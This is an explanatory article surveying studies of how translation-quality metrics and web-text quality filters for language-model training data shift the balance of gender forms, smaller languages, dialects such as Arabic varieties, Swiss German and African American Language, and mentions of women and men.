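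The broadest survey, *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller imbalance. It counted words for people and relatives, such as "woman", "father" and "person", in 55 languages, using 100,000 web pages per language from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. On average, 0.212% of all words were feminine and 0.260% masculine, so about 45% of the gendered words it counted were feminine. English was almost even, at 0.120% feminine and 0.115% masculine.

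These lists leave out pronouns and occupations, where the imbalance appears in most of the other counts. The masculine surplus in *SeamlessM4T*, for example, comes from a count that included pronouns. Some of Muller and colleagues' matches are also wrong, because the Vietnamese word *ba* can mean "father" or "three". They warn against comparing percentages between languages, because the lists are not equivalent.

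Even so, their results for FLORES, a set of English sentences translated into many languages, suggest that translation can change the gender balance. Feminine matches outnumber masculine ones by 0.121% to 0.065% in the English originals, but masculine matches lead by 0.168% to 0.082% in the Italian translations. The word lists account for some of this, but translators also add gender. In another test set, a translator turned a headline about a shark that injured a "13-year-old" into a Spanish sentence about a *niño* (boy).

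### The count that is missing

All these counts describe a corpus at one moment. No published study seems to have counted feminine and masculine forms in a real parallel corpus before and after a QE filter, so the actual loss is unknown. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) compares a news corpus before and after filtering, but its filter was designed to balance the genders. After filtering, the corpus mentioned men and women about equally often, although men were still more often the subject of a sentence. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) examines the occupations of people whom harmful-content filters remove from web text, but that analysis leaves out quality filters.

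The missing count would cost little, since Derner and colleagues spent about $70 on their eight Spanish samples. Researchers could sample both the pairs a filter keeps and the pairs it discards. If 18% of the gendered words in a corpus are feminine and the filter retains text at the Italian rates, the feminine share would be about 16% in the kept sample and 25% in the discarded one. Samples of 1,000 sentences each should be enough to detect that difference, but a smaller one would require larger samples.

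To find out how much of the difference comes from the gendered words themselves, the researchers could also rewrite each translation that has an ambiguous source, changing feminine to masculine or masculine to feminine, and score both versions. This would show how many pairs cross the threshold when only the gender changes.

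## What happens to smaller languages and regional varieties?

The same threshold can be stricter in one language than in another, so TildeOpen's developers set a separate one for each language pair. One likely cause is the uneven training data of QE metrics. The encoder learns from far more text in some languages than in others, and human ratings of translations exist for only some languages, so the metric has to extrapolate to the rest. In the measured differences, smaller languages do not consistently get lower scores.

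### The same errors in nine languages

To compare languages fairly, researchers need translations of equal quality in each of them. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for testing metrics, contains artificial ones, made from 102 English sentences in FLORES and their translations into nine languages. GPT-4o inserted serious errors into the translations one at a time, such as an omission or a phrase left in English. Native speakers threw out the insertions that had gone wrong, and the developers combined the rest into versions with up to five errors. MQM deducts five points for each serious error in any language, so versions with the same number of errors should get the same score.

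The table shows average scores. MQM ratings for training metrics exist for the first five languages but not for the last four.

| Language | CometKiwi 22: one error | Two errors | Five errors | CometKiwi 23: one error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.756 | 0.686 | 0.539 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| French | 0.786 | 0.710 | 0.554 | 0.608 | 0.475 |
| Spanish | 0.762 | 0.685 | 0.534 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
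| Chinese | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.547 | 0.663 | 0.557 |
| Japanese | 0.794 | 0.728 | 0.602 | 0.677 | 0.573 |
| Vietnamese | 0.764 | 0.704 | 0.586 | 0.649 | 0.557 |
| Indonesian | 0.761 | 0.692 | 0.555 | 0.664 | 0.563 |
| Lao | 0.745 | 0.682 | 0.579 | 0.614 | 0.529 |
| Sinhala | 0.804 | 0.727 | 0.562 | 0.741 | 0.642 |

Which languages a filter favours depends on the metric. At EuroLLM's threshold of 0.7 on CometKiwi 22, the average translation with two serious errors would pass in French, Japanese, Vietnamese and Sinhala and fail in the other five languages. The differences are larger on CometKiwi 23, where Sinhala with two errors outscores German with one. On xCOMET, which here also used a reference translation, German instead scores higher with three errors (0.740) than Sinhala (0.697) or Lao (0.637) with one.

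The scores also fall at different rates in different languages. As the number of errors rises from one to five, the CometKiwi 22 score drops by 0.24 in Sinhala but by only 0.17 in Lao. The smaller drop probably makes it harder to separate good Lao translations from bad ones, and a different threshold for Lao would not solve that problem.

The errors are synthetic, and the same number of errors may not do the same harm in every language. For example, an English phrase stands out more in Lao script than in a German sentence. The developers could check real human ratings only for German and Russian, where translations of similar quality also got different scores.

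### One threshold on a real corpus

Data from *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* shows what a single threshold does in practice. The project's models translate 19 African languages, but its developers also trained them on pairs from OPUS-100 in 38 Asian and European languages. They kept every pair that scored above 0.6 on CometKiwi 22, averaged over both translation directions. These are some of the retention rates:

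| Language paired with English | Pairs before filtering | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1,000,000 | 65% |
| Kazakh | 80,000 | 71% |
| Korean | 1,000,000 | 73% |
| German | 1,000,000 | 77% |
| French | 1,000,000 | 84% |
| Sinhala | 979,000 | 85% |
| Bengali | 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Urdu | 754,000 | 96% |

The filter discarded about a third of the Icelandic pairs and almost none of the Urdu ones. German lost more than Sinhala or Bengali, so the size of the language doesn't explain the pattern. The Icelandic data may contain more bad pairs, or the metric may score good Icelandic translations too low. Someone would have to grade a sample by hand to tell these explanations apart.

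### A language missing from the filter's training data

For Kokborok, researchers did read some of the sentence pairs that a filter would have discarded. Kokborok is a Tibeto-Burman language spoken by about 1.5 million people, mainly in the Indian state of Tripura. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, Nyalang and Debbarma (2026) used Google's Gemini Flash to translate 24,999 English sentences into Kokborok. They planned to filter the resulting pairs with LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in different languages into lists of numbers. If two sentences mean the same thing, their lists should be similar.

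LaBSE gave the Kokborok translation pairs an average similarity score of only 0.287. A threshold of 0.3 would have kept 44.6% of the pairs, and one of 0.6 only 10.0%. But Nyalang and Debbarma read pairs from across the range and found the translations acceptable even at scores between 0.04 and 0.15. LaBSE's training data contains no Kokborok, so they concluded that its scores were meaningless for the language and kept all the pairs. Adding them to 11,053 professionally translated pairs raised BLEU by 1.9 to 5.7 points in all four tests. The unfiltered pairs were therefore useful, but no system was trained on the filtered pairs, so the tests don't show how much filtering would have reduced the gain.

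Developers can train a metric for a neglected language, but collecting enough ratings is expensive. Siani, Kernerman and Kernerman (2026), in *Semi-Synthetic Parallel Data for Translation Quality Estimation*, started with about 14,000 English–Hebrew translations that a linguist had graded from 1 to 5. These were too few, and some of the models gave nearly everything a 3. The researchers then made more examples by adding errors to good translations and deducting a point for each one. The correlation between the model's scores and the labels eventually reached 0.92. However, most of those labels came from the same procedure, so this figure is weak evidence of agreement with human graders.

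One type of inserted error could also create a gender gap. Siani and colleagues changed the gender or number of single words, but in Hebrew such a change can produce another correct translation. "I live in Haifa" is *ani gar be-Haifa* for a male speaker and *ani gara be-Haifa* for a female speaker. The researchers describe no check for such cases. If the original translations were mostly masculine, a metric trained on this data could learn to penalise correct feminine forms.

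### Filters for African languages

*TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* compared three metrics as filters: AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET, which were designed for African languages, and MetricX. For each metric, it selected the top two million synthetic pairs per language and fine-tuned the same 2-billion-parameter model on them. It also tried a combined score. The table shows the improvement over random selection for translation from English. The last row is chrF++, which uses no trained model and measures how many short character sequences and words a translation shares with a human reference.

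| Judged by | SSA-COMET filter | AfriCOMET filter | MetricX filter | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | +0.94% | +0.80% | +0.28% | +1.08% |
| SSA-COMET | +4.85% | +3.02% | +2.25% | +4.32% |
| MetricX | +5.84% | +4.52% | +13.3% | +9.57% |
| chrF++ | +1.22% | 0 | −0.16% | +0.73% |

The models trained on data selected by SSA-COMET and MetricX each scored highest on the metric that selected their data, the same interference that Pombal and colleagues found for larger languages. No single metric was best throughout, and the gains on chrF++ were small. In translation into English, on both test sets with separate results, every filter beat random selection on the learned metrics but did worse on chrF++. On FLORES, for example, random selection scored 52.9 on chrF++, and the filters scored between 51.7 and 52.3. Overall, the results support filtering less clearly than the learned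 metrics alone suggest.

The combined score is the average of three robust z-scores. For each metric and translation direction, the developers compute

*z* = ± 0.6745 (*x* − *m*) / MAD,

where *x* is the pair's score and *m* is the median score of a set of human translations. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those scores from *m*. The sign is negative for MetricX, where lower is better, and the constant makes *z* comparable to a number of standard deviations. A *z* of 0 therefore means that a pair scores as well as a typical human translation in the same language, which removes much of the difference in scale between languages.

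The final filter for synthetic data requires a combined score of about 0.68. If the scores of the human translations are roughly symmetric around the median, only about a quarter of them reach that level on any one metric, so the filter would discard most of the human translations that define its scale. The machine translations it keeps score higher than typical human translations but are not necessarily better.

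Even calibrated scores can leave languages with very different amounts of data. In the project's best mixture of existing open-source data, the filter kept about 24,000 of 3.5 million Southern Sotho pairs (0.7%) but 883,000 of 3.3 million Wolof pairs (27%). The Sotho data may simply be worse. The three metrics' training data also covers only some of the 19 languages, and the developers leave the question of how filtering affects the others to future work.

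They also tested whether the scoring direction matters, since a metric can give a pair a different score when the source and translation are swapped. Scoring each pair in the model's translation direction worked best on the learned metrics. Scoring in the opposite direction made the results 12.0% worse on MetricX and 3.1% worse on SSA-COMET. It made almost no difference on chrF++ (+0.1%), so part of the apparent harm may again come from judging a filter with its own metric. As a shortcut, Peter and colleagues scored every pair only from English, and this result suggests that doing so carries some risk for translation into English.

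### How strict a web filter can be

Quality classifiers for web pages need examples of good text, which are scarce in many languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one classifier on examples from many languages. They used it to select web pages in several languages and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection.

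When 15% of the pages were kept instead of 10%, average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 40.6% to 42.1% in French and from 38.6% to 39.0% in Spanish. Changing the random seed for the classifier's training sample shifted the French result by 0.8 points, so the French gain of 1.5 points is probably real, but the Spanish gain of 0.4 points may be chance.

For Arabic, a much more lenient filter worked best. Accuracy was 37.6% when the researchers kept 56% of the pages, 37.1% when they kept 20%, and 37.0% when they kept 10%. Because there was less Arabic text, they had to repeat the selected pages five times at 20% and ten times at 10%. The lower accuracy could come from the repetition or from the loss of variety. These effects are hard to separate for a developer with a small corpus, because a strict filter leaves too little text for a long training run without repeating pages.

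A classifier can also work in a language for which it has no examples. Models trained on French pages reached 41.5% accuracy when the pages were selected by a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples, and 40.9% when the classifier was trained on French. The difference is within the variation between seeds, so the two classifiers were about equally good. But their encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, had already learned French from a large amount of text, so the result may not extend to a language like Kokborok. Turki and colleagues trained models only for French, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, which are all large languages.

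### Dialects and regional varieties

Most metrics also have no input for the regional variety that a translation should use. Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but speak dialects that differ considerably from it and from each other. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) had LLMs translate English sentences into Modern Standard Arabic and the Arabic of 15 countries. They found that xCOMET largely gave standard Arabic higher scores than correct dialect. Giving the metric a reference translation in the dialect only partly reduced this bias.

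People checked 100 sentences that four models had translated into Egyptian Arabic. EuroLLM-9B scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy but 36.4 for dialect, because it mostly wrote standard Arabic. Jais-2-70B, a model specialised in Arabic, scored 94.6 for accuracy and 98.5 for dialect. Since the two were almost equally accurate, preferring EuroLLM's wording would mainly mean preferring standard Arabic. The check is small, and Jon and colleagues say it needs more data.

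Other researchers also distrust learned metrics for Arabic dialects. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for classifying translation errors, leaves COMET out of its comparison for this reason. *Ara-HOPE* (2025), a method for human evaluation, points out that the pretrained models inside such metrics were usually trained on too little dialect text.

Swiss German has no standard spelling, so a metric must also recognise different spellings of the same word. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, tested this with groups of three translations. A and B mean the same but differ in spelling, such as *sechs* and *sächs* for "six". C resembles A but has a different meaning, for example because *behandlet* ("treated") has become *beschtraft* ("punished"). A metric succeeds if

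|*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>| < min(*s*<sub>A</sub>, *s*<sub>B</sub>) − *s*<sub>C</sub>,

where each *s* is a score. In other words, the change of meaning must cost more than the change of spelling. CometKiwi 22 succeeded in 24% of cases for the Bern dialect and 29% for Zurich. Aepli and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 50%, but that seems too high. Under their formula, random scores would usually succeed only about one time in six, since C must come last and by a large enough margin. CometKiwi therefore did better than chance but still failed in most cases.

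It was much better at ranking whole translation systems. Its average scores correlated with human ratings at 0.95 for Bern and 0.88 for Zurich. For single sentences, Kendall's correlation, a different measure of agreement, was only about 0.14 for both. Good results at ranking systems are therefore no evidence that a metric can filter dialect text.

Training on more dialect text helps. Aepli and colleagues trained their own QE metric, then a second version whose encoder they had first trained on 500,000 Swiss German sentences. The success rate rose from 13% to 29% for Bern and from 15% to 30% for Zurich. They adapted the test from work by Sun and colleagues on Brazilian and European Portuguese, which, unlike Swiss German, have standard spellings. Existing metrics also handled the differences between those varieties poorly, and training on several varieties improved them.

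Filtering a corpus with such scores will probably remove a larger share of its dialect text than of its standard text. The same concern applies to African American Language in English web filters. This loss is an inference, because these studies of Arabic, Swiss German and Portuguese tested scores but did not filter a corpus. An existing type of classifier could measure the loss for Portuguese if developers ran it on a corpus before and after filtering. *Tradutor* (2025), a translation project for European Portuguese, uses one to estimate what share of its translations are in the European rather than the Brazilian variety. It divides this share by the share in human reference translations to correct for the classifier's errors.

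## Whose writing do quality filters for web text discard?

Studies have found that quality filters for English web text tended to favour writing from urban and better-educated places, by journalists and researchers, and in mainstream English over African American Language. Much of the difference comes from topic and style, which the studies only partly separate from the author's background.

### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

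Web pages rarely identify their authors in any detail. The first study to make this kind of measurement, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), therefore used high-school newspapers, which belong to one genre and have known addresses.

They first rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of words. Its positive examples were 240 million words, in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText (pages that were popular on Reddit). Its negative examples were the same amount of random web text. The score is the estimated probability that a text belongs with the positive examples.

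The researchers scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US schools. For 968 of the schools, they combined the average score with official data on the school and its surroundings. They then fitted linear regressions to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The table gives the effects in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and asterisks mark those that are statistically significant.

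| Characteristic | Main model | With pupils' race added | With 2016 vote added |
|---|---|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9* | −7.3* | −2.1 |
| All adults have a degree instead of none | +5.9* | +4.9* | +6.7* |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0* | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Twice as many pupils | +0.6* | +0.5* | +0.6* |
| Public instead of private school | +1.5* | +2.0* | +1.7* |
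| All votes Republican instead of none | – | – | −11.4* |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have a degree and a typical home costs $400,000. Another is in an entirely rural county, in an area where 20% of adults have a degree and a typical home costs $100,000. The main model predicts a gap of 11.3 points between the two schools: 6.9 from the urban-rural difference, 2.4 from education and 2.0 from home values.

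The evidence on wealth is the weakest. Home values are no longer significant once the regression includes race, and the rural effect disappears once it includes voting. Rural areas tend to vote Republican, so a regression can't cleanly separate the two. The share of Black pupils has no significant effect, while the share of Asian pupils has a significant positive one, but Asian pupils also tend to live where homes cost more. All the characteristics together explain only 14 to 16% of the variation between schools.

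These regressions also don't control for topic, which strongly affects the score. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues found that articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. If urban schools publish more political commentary, their articles could score higher because of their topics rather than how their pupils write.

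Gururangan and colleagues measured quality scores but did not discard any text. GPT-3's developers sampled pages at random but gave low-scoring pages a lower chance of inclusion, so some could remain in the data.

A filter with these preferences might still be defensible if its scores matched other ideas of merit. The researchers tried three:

- **Factual reliability.** They found no significant difference between 9,900 articles from reliable news sites and 7,700 from unreliable ones. An article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.
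- **Exam grades.** For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test for learners of English, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, and those on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05.
- **Literary prizes.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels. They even scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

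The essays are the best evidence that the filter's scores depend on something other than skill, since examiners had graded them all. But they don't fully separate topic from style either, because people tend to answer the travel question with personal stories.

### Language ideology

Gururangan and colleagues describe the filter's preferences as a "language ideology". Sociolinguists use this term for common, often unspoken beliefs about language that justify how a society uses it. A typical example is the belief that a language's standard variety is inherently clearer or more correct than other varieties. The term does not imply a political doctrine or that the developers meant to exclude anyone.

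The argument is that developers choose Wikipedia, books and news as their examples of good text, that men, white people and people with more money and education write a disproportionate share of these, and that a classifier trained on them therefore gives higher scores to similar writing in the rest of the web. The developers may have wanted only to remove spam and boilerplate, but the filter also ranks all other text by how closely it resembles the examples.

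The researchers conclude that no selection of text is neutral and that the right choice depends on the model's purpose. They apply this to their own comparisons too, noting that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes had gone to white authors and 84% to men. This idea helps show that "quality" involves a choice, but it doesn't show which choices do harm. A model for drafting legal letters may well need more formal prose than one for chatting with teenagers.

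Standard language also affects models before any filter runs. According to *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a sociolinguistic study of non-standard language and AI, universal schooling and mass literacy spread standard languages and so produced a body of text large and uniform enough for language models to learn from.

### Websites and the people behind them

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) conducted a much larger study, *AboutMe*, using the "about" pages on which website owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million English-language sites and automatically extracted each owner's topic, country and, for individuals, occupation or other social role. They did not try to infer race or gender, which people state less often.

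The researchers then took one other page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it. Five compare a text with reference material such as Wikipedia, one applies the hand-written rules that Google DeepMind used for its Gopher model, and four detect whether a text is in English. For most filters, the researchers simulated keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages and, separately, removing the bottom-scoring 10%. If a filter treated a group's pages like everyone else's, it would keep 10% of them in the first simulation and remove 10% in the second.

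The table shows some of the highest rates for four of the filters. The first is the replica of GPT-3's filter.

| Examples of good text | Share of pages in the top 10% | Share of pages in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages popular on Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
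| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia articles | Prize laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

The favoured occupations reflect the examples used to train the filters. Reddit users link to a lot of technology and news, and Wikipedia has many articles on musicians and prize winners. Lucy and colleagues also found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five filters, though the relationship was small.

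Part of this comes from what people write about their work. When pages used more of the vocabulary of their author's occupation than usual, those from high-scoring occupations scored even higher, while those from low-scoring occupations scored the same or lower. Professional detail therefore doesn't raise the score of a home inspector's page about damp basements.

The filters did not always favour the more powerful group. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can pay for editing. Within the same topic, nearly all the filters still favoured individuals' pages. A country's economic output was not significantly related to the scores of its pages.

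For authors in Asia, the language detectors matter more than the quality filters. The detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an East Asian site as one from a Northern European site. Pages from Asia scored lowest on all four detectors even when the researchers controlled for topic, so the many product catalogues on East Asian sites don't fully explain the gap. Some of these pages were in English but contained names of people, places or products that caused detection errors. Others mixed English with another language or included a translation, so the detectors can exclude people's English writing from an English corpus because they also write in Chinese.

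Topic generally had a stronger effect on quality filtering than region or whether the author was an individual. The topic "fashion, women" was among the most heavily filtered, with the Gopher rules removing 47% of its pages. This is not evidence that the filters discard women's writing, because when the researchers read a sample of pages from such topics, the low-scoring ones mostly listed product names and specifications.

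Newer filters produce similar differences. *QuRating* (2024) describes a model that imitates GPT-3.5's judgments on four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and required expertise. For each criterion, the developers selected 10% of the pages in the AboutMe data by random sampling that favoured highly rated pages. Selection for required expertise kept 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who call themselves "mommy". Selection for writing style kept 17% of the pages by art therapists and 8% of those by YouTubers. The differences were far larger when the developers took the top-rated 10% instead of sampling.

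A filter for expertise is supposed to favour researchers, so the first of these results is to be expected. But a developer who selects for expertise also decides to include less writing by mothers about motherhood.

### African American Language

The school newspapers and the AboutMe data do not identify which variety of English a text is written in. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined one variety, African American Language (AAL). Many African Americans speak AAL, which has its own grammatical rules. For example, speakers can leave out forms of "be", as in "he at home", or use "be" for a habit, as in "he be driving". The researchers compare AAL with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia.

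They took equal numbers of documents in each variety from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection, and scored them with 16 filters. They identified each document's variety with a classifier trained on tweets, requiring a probability of at least 80%. The filters included a language detector, a toxicity filter, the classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and LLMs prompted to rate a text.

Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the AAL documents, including the language detector and the toxicity filter. Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains mostly mainstream English. Music may be the reason, since many of the documents that the dialect classifier picks out contain rappers' names, and Lucy and colleagues found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia favours pages about music.

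Deas and colleagues also compared AAL from transcripts of conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The higher scores for conversations do little to keep their speakers' language in the data, because the web contains few such transcripts. This part of the study did not include mainstream English, so it cannot show whether the filters are less likely to keep text because it is in AAL.

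The main result, 13 filters out of 16, has a more serious weakness. Three AAL speakers with a background in linguistics checked about 1,000 documents that the dialect classifier had flagged in C4, another web corpus. The share in which they found identifiable features of AAL fell as the classifier became more confident:

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents with AAL features |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
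| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 23.0% |

Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, more than two thirds of the "AAL" documents in the filter test contained no recognisable AAL. In that case, the filters may have scored them lower partly because they were junk. The mainstream documents were also about one and a half times as long on average, and many quality filters favour longer texts.

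Even real features of AAL do not reliably show who wrote a text. In the filtered version of C4, the three readers thought that 51% of the documents with such features were probably not by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Removing these texts does not harm AAL speakers and may keep caricatures of their dialect out of the training data.

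Deas and colleagues also counted flagged documents in whole corpora. About 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb were flagged, compared with 0.0009% in its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, or about a thirtieth of the share. A list of banned words had a smaller effect on C4, where it removed 37% of the flagged documents but only 8% of all documents. Many flagged documents are not AAL, so these figures don't measure the loss of AAL itself. But a thirtyfold drop is so large that FineWeb-Edu very probably contains a much smaller share of AAL than FineWeb does.

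### The same page in the style of Wikipedia

A cleaner way to test whether a filter reacts to style is to change the style and keep the content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did this by having an LLM rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to add no facts, omit nothing, and keep the length within 10% of the original. They tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA.

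| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that rise from 2 or lower to the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, labels by Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, labels by Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

In one example, someone describes a cup of tea with chocolate chips as "one of the most perfect" they have had. The rewritten version adds a heading and changes "I" to "a user", but contains no more information about tea. Rewriting raised the text's score from 0.52 to 2.76. The score for a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score for a page about a classroom activity on binary code, which was already 4.17, hardly changed. In a second sample of 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average FineWeb-Edu score rose in every area.

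This suggests how a filter can disadvantage a group without identifying it. If some people more often write in the first person, address the reader or leave out headings, their pages will score lower than an encyclopedic account of the same facts. GPT-3's filter, which works quite differently, also gave lower scores to texts containing "I" and "you".

Some of the increase may be deserved, because the FineWeb-Edu prompt explicitly rewards coherent and clear writing, and a rewrite can make a muddled page easier to follow. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that some of the rewrites must contain errors. For most pages, the new style did not change the filter's decision.

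The labels contribute to the problem too. Three people graded each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary pages. Still, a small classifier trained on such labels will also score certain kinds of text too high.

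### Is standard prose better training data?

Developers can reply that they select this kind of prose because it trains better models, including in languages other than English. *Repetition over Diversity* (April 2026) reports that German models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered set than from one pass over a larger set. The filters selected text that was coherent, dense with facts and clear in its teaching. None of these criteria mentions dialect or the author's background, and a text in any variety of German could in principle meet them.

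The QuRating experiments help to show which part of "standard, informative prose" does the work. The developers trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, selected by one criterion at a time, and averaged their results on ten tasks:

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 |
| Writing style | 45.0 |
| Required expertise | 46.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 46.2 |
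| Educational value | 46.7 |

Selecting for writing style gained almost nothing, while selecting for educational value gained 1.8 points, so the benefit seems to come mainly from a text's content. If that also holds for larger models, developers could give up much of the preference for polished style with little loss in performance. In practice, however, the ratings overlap. The classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested give higher scores for style even though their labels are supposed to measure educational value.

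Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test of whether a score measures quality. If one text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does, because clean text is easier to learn from. They observed this effect when they mixed clean documents with deliberately corrupted ones, but not when a quality classifier made the selection. They concluded that such a classifier mostly measures similarity in style or subject.

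Some researchers also doubt that filters need to be so strict. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026) compares filtered web data with the unfiltered pool and finds pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. One standard set of filters it tests keeps only 13% of the data.

The usual tests are also poorly suited to detecting when a model gets worse for speakers of a dialect. Deas and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks draw on academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain AAL. A model can therefore score higher on them while getting worse at understanding AAL speakers.

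Researchers could separate the effect of dialect from that of topic by having native speakers write the same texts in AAL and in mainstream English, then scoring both versions with each filter. Pairs like *accademica* and *accademico* isolate the effect of gender in the same way. None of these studies of web filters included such dialect pairs, so it is unclear how much of the lower score for AAL documents is due to the dialect itself.

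## Which people do filters remove as subjects of text and images?

Some filters remove women more often than men, and others do the reverse. In the broadest test on English web text, word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed mentions of women at higher rates, while quality classifiers removed mentions of men at higher rates. Two image filters also differed in which gender they removed more often, although one study counted faces and the other counted captions.

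### Named people on web pages

For the text experiment in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl and used software to find people's names. They matched the names with Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia that records people's gender, birthplace and occupation. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database. The researchers divided these mentions by the person's gender and by Western or "post-colonial" origin. The post-colonial group also includes some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

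They applied seven filters: two lists of offensive words, three classifiers for toxic language, and two imitations of GPT-3's quality classifier. Each quality classifier learned from 50,000 good documents, from either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, and 50,000 random web pages. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. The last column, calculated from these rates, gives women's share of the remaining mentions. Women's share was 21.5% before filtering.

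| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Toxicity: Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| Toxicity: fastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Toxicity: profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
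| Quality: Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality: OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers hardly change women's share because they remove so little. The OpenWebText classifier raises women's share by more than three points, even though it removes about 7,300 mentions of Western women per sample, nearly eight times as many as the C4 word list.

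Stranisci and Hardmeier write that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, but their figures contain two small exceptions. Perspective removed equal shares of post-colonial men and women, and the Hatebase list removed post-colonial men slightly more often than Western women.

These filters remove more women partly because they remove pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common occupations before filtering. For men, the occupations were much the same before and after filtering. Developers who want to exclude pornography may accept this loss, but a word list also matches harmless sentences. One of the five most frequent matches from the Hatebase list was "married to", a phrase that appears in many ordinary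 biographies.

It is less clear why the quality classifiers removed more men. There are two possible explanations, neither of which the study tested. The classifiers may have favoured topics such as music, as the Wikipedia-trained classifier in Lucy and colleagues' study did, since the women in the samples were most often actors and singers, while writers and politicians ranked higher among the men. Long lists of names, such as sports results, could also contribute, because discarding one page can remove hundreds of mentions of men.

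### Why this fits with the translation results

These results concern mentions of women, so they are consistent with the finding that translation metrics tend to score feminine word forms lower. A filter can keep every English sentence about Marie Curie and still discard Italian translations that use the feminine nouns *accademica* or *bibliotecaria*.

The minimal pairs in the translation tests also rule out topic as an explanation for any gender differences in the results. On web pages, men and women appear in texts on different topics, so the quality classifiers could remove more mentions of men because of topic alone.

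One corpus could show both effects if developers filtered English pages with the OpenWebText classifier, translated them into Italian, and filtered the translations with CometKiwi. The first filter could raise the share of famous women in the text, and the second could lower the share of feminine nouns.

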